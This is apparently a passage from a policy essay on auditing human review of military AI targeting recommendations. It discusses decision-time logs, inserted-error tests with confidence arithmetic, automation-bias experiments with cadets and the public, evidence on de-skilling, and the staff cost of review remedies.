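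In April Hegseth told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," according to Bloomberg's *Hegseth Calls Amodei a ‘Lunatic’ and Defends Pentagon Use of AI*. When Senator Jacky Rosen asked whether there would always be a human in the loop, he did not answer directly. In May Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating" and that such policies should change more often (The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*).

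Hegseth and the witnesses could both be right. A person can formally make every decision and still catch none of the machine's mistakes. An inspector could check whether that is happening, but Congress has not settled what to measure. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reviews six Senate bills. Nearly all require some form of human control, but none specifies how much time or information a reviewer needs. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, a House committee's draft defence bill would extend Directive 3000.09 to software that plans operations or recommends targets.

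### Time and refusals

The inspector can start with the time each decision takes, because software can easily record it. The log should show when the reviewer opened the file, which images and reports they looked at, and when they gave approval. Averages are misleading here, because an average of one minute could mean that 90 approvals out of 100 took five seconds each and the other ten took more than nine minutes.

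If a reviewer gave approval before opening the latest image, nobody checked that image before the approval. A long review is much weaker evidence that someone did check, since the reviewer may have been on the phone. Logs could also settle disputes about past operations. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to judge Lavender's targets were probably wrong.

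The second step is to count how often reviewers change or refuse a recommendation. A low count can mean that the software is rarely wrong or that reviewers miss its errors. Suppose one staff uses software that is wrong once in 100 recommendations and catches every error. Another uses software that is wrong ten times in 100 and catches one error in ten. Both staffs refuse 1% of recommendations, but the second accepts nine bad ones in every 100.

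The inspector should also count how many refusals a superior overrules. Just Security cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the Minab strike. If that is correct, a more attentive reviewer might not have changed the outcome.

### Inserting known errors

In the third step, the inspector can tell the two staffs apart by writing recommendations that contain known errors, mixing them with real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, with software that adds images of guns and bombs to scans of real luggage.

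Suppose the reviewers catch all 60 inserted errors. If they really missed 5% of errors, they would still have about a 5% chance of catching 60 in a row, so the inspector can't rule out a miss rate that high. When reviewers miss nothing, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly

highest plausible miss rate = 3 ÷ number of errors inserted

If reviewers catch all 60 errors in a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on their miss rate is about 5%. A single miss would raise the limit to about 8%, and lowering it to 1% takes 300 errors without a miss. If software is wrong about 20 targets in 1,000, reviewers who miss 5% of errors let through an average of one wrong target per 1,000.

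The 5% applies to the whole team. If ten reviewers each caught six errors, any one of them could still miss up to 39% of errors.

The same arithmetic would apply to Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill, which requires proof that AI systems used in applying force make errors no more often than trained operators. If operators are wrong 1% of the time, testers would need about 300 trials without an error to show that the software is at least as good.

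The result applies only to the kinds of error the inspector inserted. Reviewers who catch 60 hospitals on the no-strike list may still miss a radio signal attached to the wrong ship. Some of the inserted errors should be omissions, where the software fails to raise an alarm it should. War on the Rocks describes a "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander sees. An inspector can test for this by removing a good option from the list and seeing whether anyone asks for it.

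If the inspector inserts errors frequently, the test is easier than the job, because people look harder when they expect to find something. But at one error per 200 recommendations, inserting 60 errors takes 12,000 recommendations, which is 12 days' work for a staff that handles 1,000 a day.

Somebody might also act on a fake target, so the software has to block any order that results from a test case, and the inspector has to tell the reviewer afterwards that the case was a test. Missile-warning and air defence crews should take the test on a simulator, because test data in live computers caused the false alarm of November 1979.

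### Workload, and working without the AI

Next, the inspector repeats the test at different workloads. Suppose reviewers catch 57 errors out of 60 when they handle six targets an hour, 54 at 12 an hour and 33 at 40 an hour. The gap between 57 and 54 could easily be chance, but the drop to 33 is too large for that. The commander then knows that reviewers start missing many more errors somewhere between 12 and 40 targets an hour, and can test 20 and 30 to find out where. The inspector should also test the last two hours of a night shift separately. Even a good result may overstate how well the staff would do in a real operation, because an exercise lacks the pressure of a real launcher about to drive away.

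Finally, the inspector switches the AI off and gives the staff similar problems. They will be slower, so the inspector compares the quality of their decisions only on the targets they finish. If they can no longer tell a launcher from a fuel truck, they were probably not checking the software's identifications when it was on. A good result shows that they are able to check the software, though they may still not do so when it is on.

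This last test makes less sense for the fastest weapons. Nobody can do Phalanx's job by hand against a missile five seconds away, so the inspector should ask whether the crew can switch to another defence, such as decoys.

### Experiments on automation bias

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries in an experiment similar to the inserted-error test. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds, after answering, they received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

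People who knew least about AI changed their answer after 20% of the AI's recommendations. The figure was 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. Harder rounds raised switching by 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by 1.7. These effects are modest, and switching is the right thing to do when the AI's advice is correct.

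For the 2026 study, which looked at errors, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had been to university and were no older than 25. The results cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the answer, and only cases where the AI contradicted a participant's first answer.

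| | Young public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft identified correctly in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Cases where the AI contradicted the first answer | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of those cases | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected a right answer, as a share of those cases | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Switched when the AI was wrong, after statistical adjustment | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row is the best measure of automation bias, because it leaves out the cases where the AI was right. The cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public did. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (15.0% to 21.3% for the public and 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets).

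The cadets look less impressive once their refusals of good advice are included. If their 20 mistakes were 8.3% of the cases with wrong advice, there were about 240 such cases and about 275 with right advice. They rejected the right advice 229 times, so they turned down about 83% of the good advice and 92% of the bad. They mostly just kept their first answer, but an inspector who counted only the errors caught would have rated them excellent.

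Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training probably explains the cadets' advantage, though they say they cannot prove it. The practice scores suggest another explanation. Members of the public scored 52%, about what guessing between two answers would produce, so many had little reason to trust their own judgement. The statistical adjustment accounts for practice scores, but the groups also differed in motivation and were surveyed three years apart.

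Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser was well tested, 8.5% of the time compared with 4.6%. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust. The result also shows that a label can influence officers, since the description in this experiment was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

Neither experiment isolates time pressure. The harder rounds combined less time with a hidden feature of the aircraft and always came last, so any of these could explain the extra switching. The participants also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas Maven users often see the software's suggestion first, which probably makes it harder to disagree. The design also could not measure omissions, such as the failure at Minab, where some staff relied on an alert that never came.

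Direct evidence on soldiers is otherwise thin. Kahn and colleagues report that military respondents in work by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow trusted AI in theory but were cautious about how to use it. That research measured attitudes, which may not predict what a tired officer does. A review of other fields by Lyell and Coiera, also cited in the 2026 study, found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. A more accurate system may therefore need more frequent inserted errors to keep its reviewers alert.

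### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who relies on software for years may lose the ability to notice its errors. Just Security warns of this "de-skilling" among targeting staff but cites no experiment. The Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act, a bill by Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, would require the Pentagon to study how AI affects its personnel's performance and whether they keep their skills.

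The clearest evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found growths that could become cancer in 28% of patients before the clinics adopted it and 22% a few months afterwards. The study was not randomized, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. The result still deserves armies' attention because the doctors were experienced specialists and the decline came quickly.

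The evidence on critical thinking is weaker. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about the task. But the participants were rating their own thinking, and people may hand over to AI the tasks that need little thought.

Targeting staff may lose skill at a different rate from Polish doctors, or may not lose any. Repeating the test without AI every few months would show how much they lose, if any. Regular practice without the software is also a precaution that causes fairly little disruption. A staff that works this way for one shift in 20 loses at most 5% of its output, and can choose quiet days.

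### What a real check would cost

For planned targets, a serious review takes less staff time than the speed of modern campaigns suggests. In a court filing in June 2026, described by Just Security, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that Maven, with help from the chatbot Grok, had supported strikes on 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. Reviewing each target for ten minutes would take 333 officer-hours, or between three and four officers on duty throughout the 96 hours. The table uses the same 2,000 targets to estimate what four remedies would require.

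| Remedy | Cost in time | Tempo at which it is feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum review of ten minutes | 333 officer-hours, and at least ten minutes' delay per target | Hours or days |
| Second reviewer for the riskiest 10% | 33 more officer-hours, and up to ten minutes' extra delay | Hours or days, or minutes if both work at once |
| AI that looks for reasons not to strike | About a minute of computing, plus 25 officer-hours if it objects to 15% of targets and each objection takes five minutes | Minutes or longer |
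| Limit of 48 targets per officer in an eight-hour shift | No extra work, but a queue when targets arrive in bursts | Hours or days |

These figures cover reading and judging what is already in the file, not gathering new intelligence.

A minimum review time prevents three-second approvals, but it can't make anyone pay attention. The minimum can be shorter for a mobile launcher, perhaps two minutes. A five-second minimum, as in the proposal to Congress, prevents only the most careless approvals.

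A second reviewer can catch errors that the first misses. If each reviewer misses 20% of errors and they work independently, only 4% will get past both. If the second can see that the first has approved the work, the figure will be closer to 20%. The two should also have different expertise. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine that ordinary planning has checks built in because it involves many planners who know different things.

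Somebody has to decide which cases count as high-risk. A bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would send uncertain or unusual outputs for extra human review. That is sensible, but software can report high confidence in a wrong answer, as it would if its database listed a school as a barracks. Any target near homes should get a second reviewer regardless of the reported confidence.

War on the Rocks favours the third remedy, an AI critic that tests each recommendation, but acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. The critic is most useful if it has data that the first system lacks, such as a recent commercial image. The main danger is that officers will assume a recommendation is sound whenever the critic raises no objection. An inspector should therefore include in the test some errors that the critic is known to miss.

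A limit on targets per shift keeps the other checks from being rushed. The limit should be based on the workload test, since 48 is only the number of ten-minute reviews that fit in a shift. If 100 targets arrive together and four officers are on duty, the last target waits more than four hours, so urgent targets need their own reviewers.

None of these remedies works when a crew has ten seconds, so the inspector has to test the advance authorization instead, by running recordings of airliners and friendly jets through the system's settings and counting how many it would have fired at. Even if it would have fired at none of 3,000 recorded flights, the true error rate could still be one in 1,000. At that rate, if 10,000 friendly aircraft flew past a battery, it could mark ten of them as targets.
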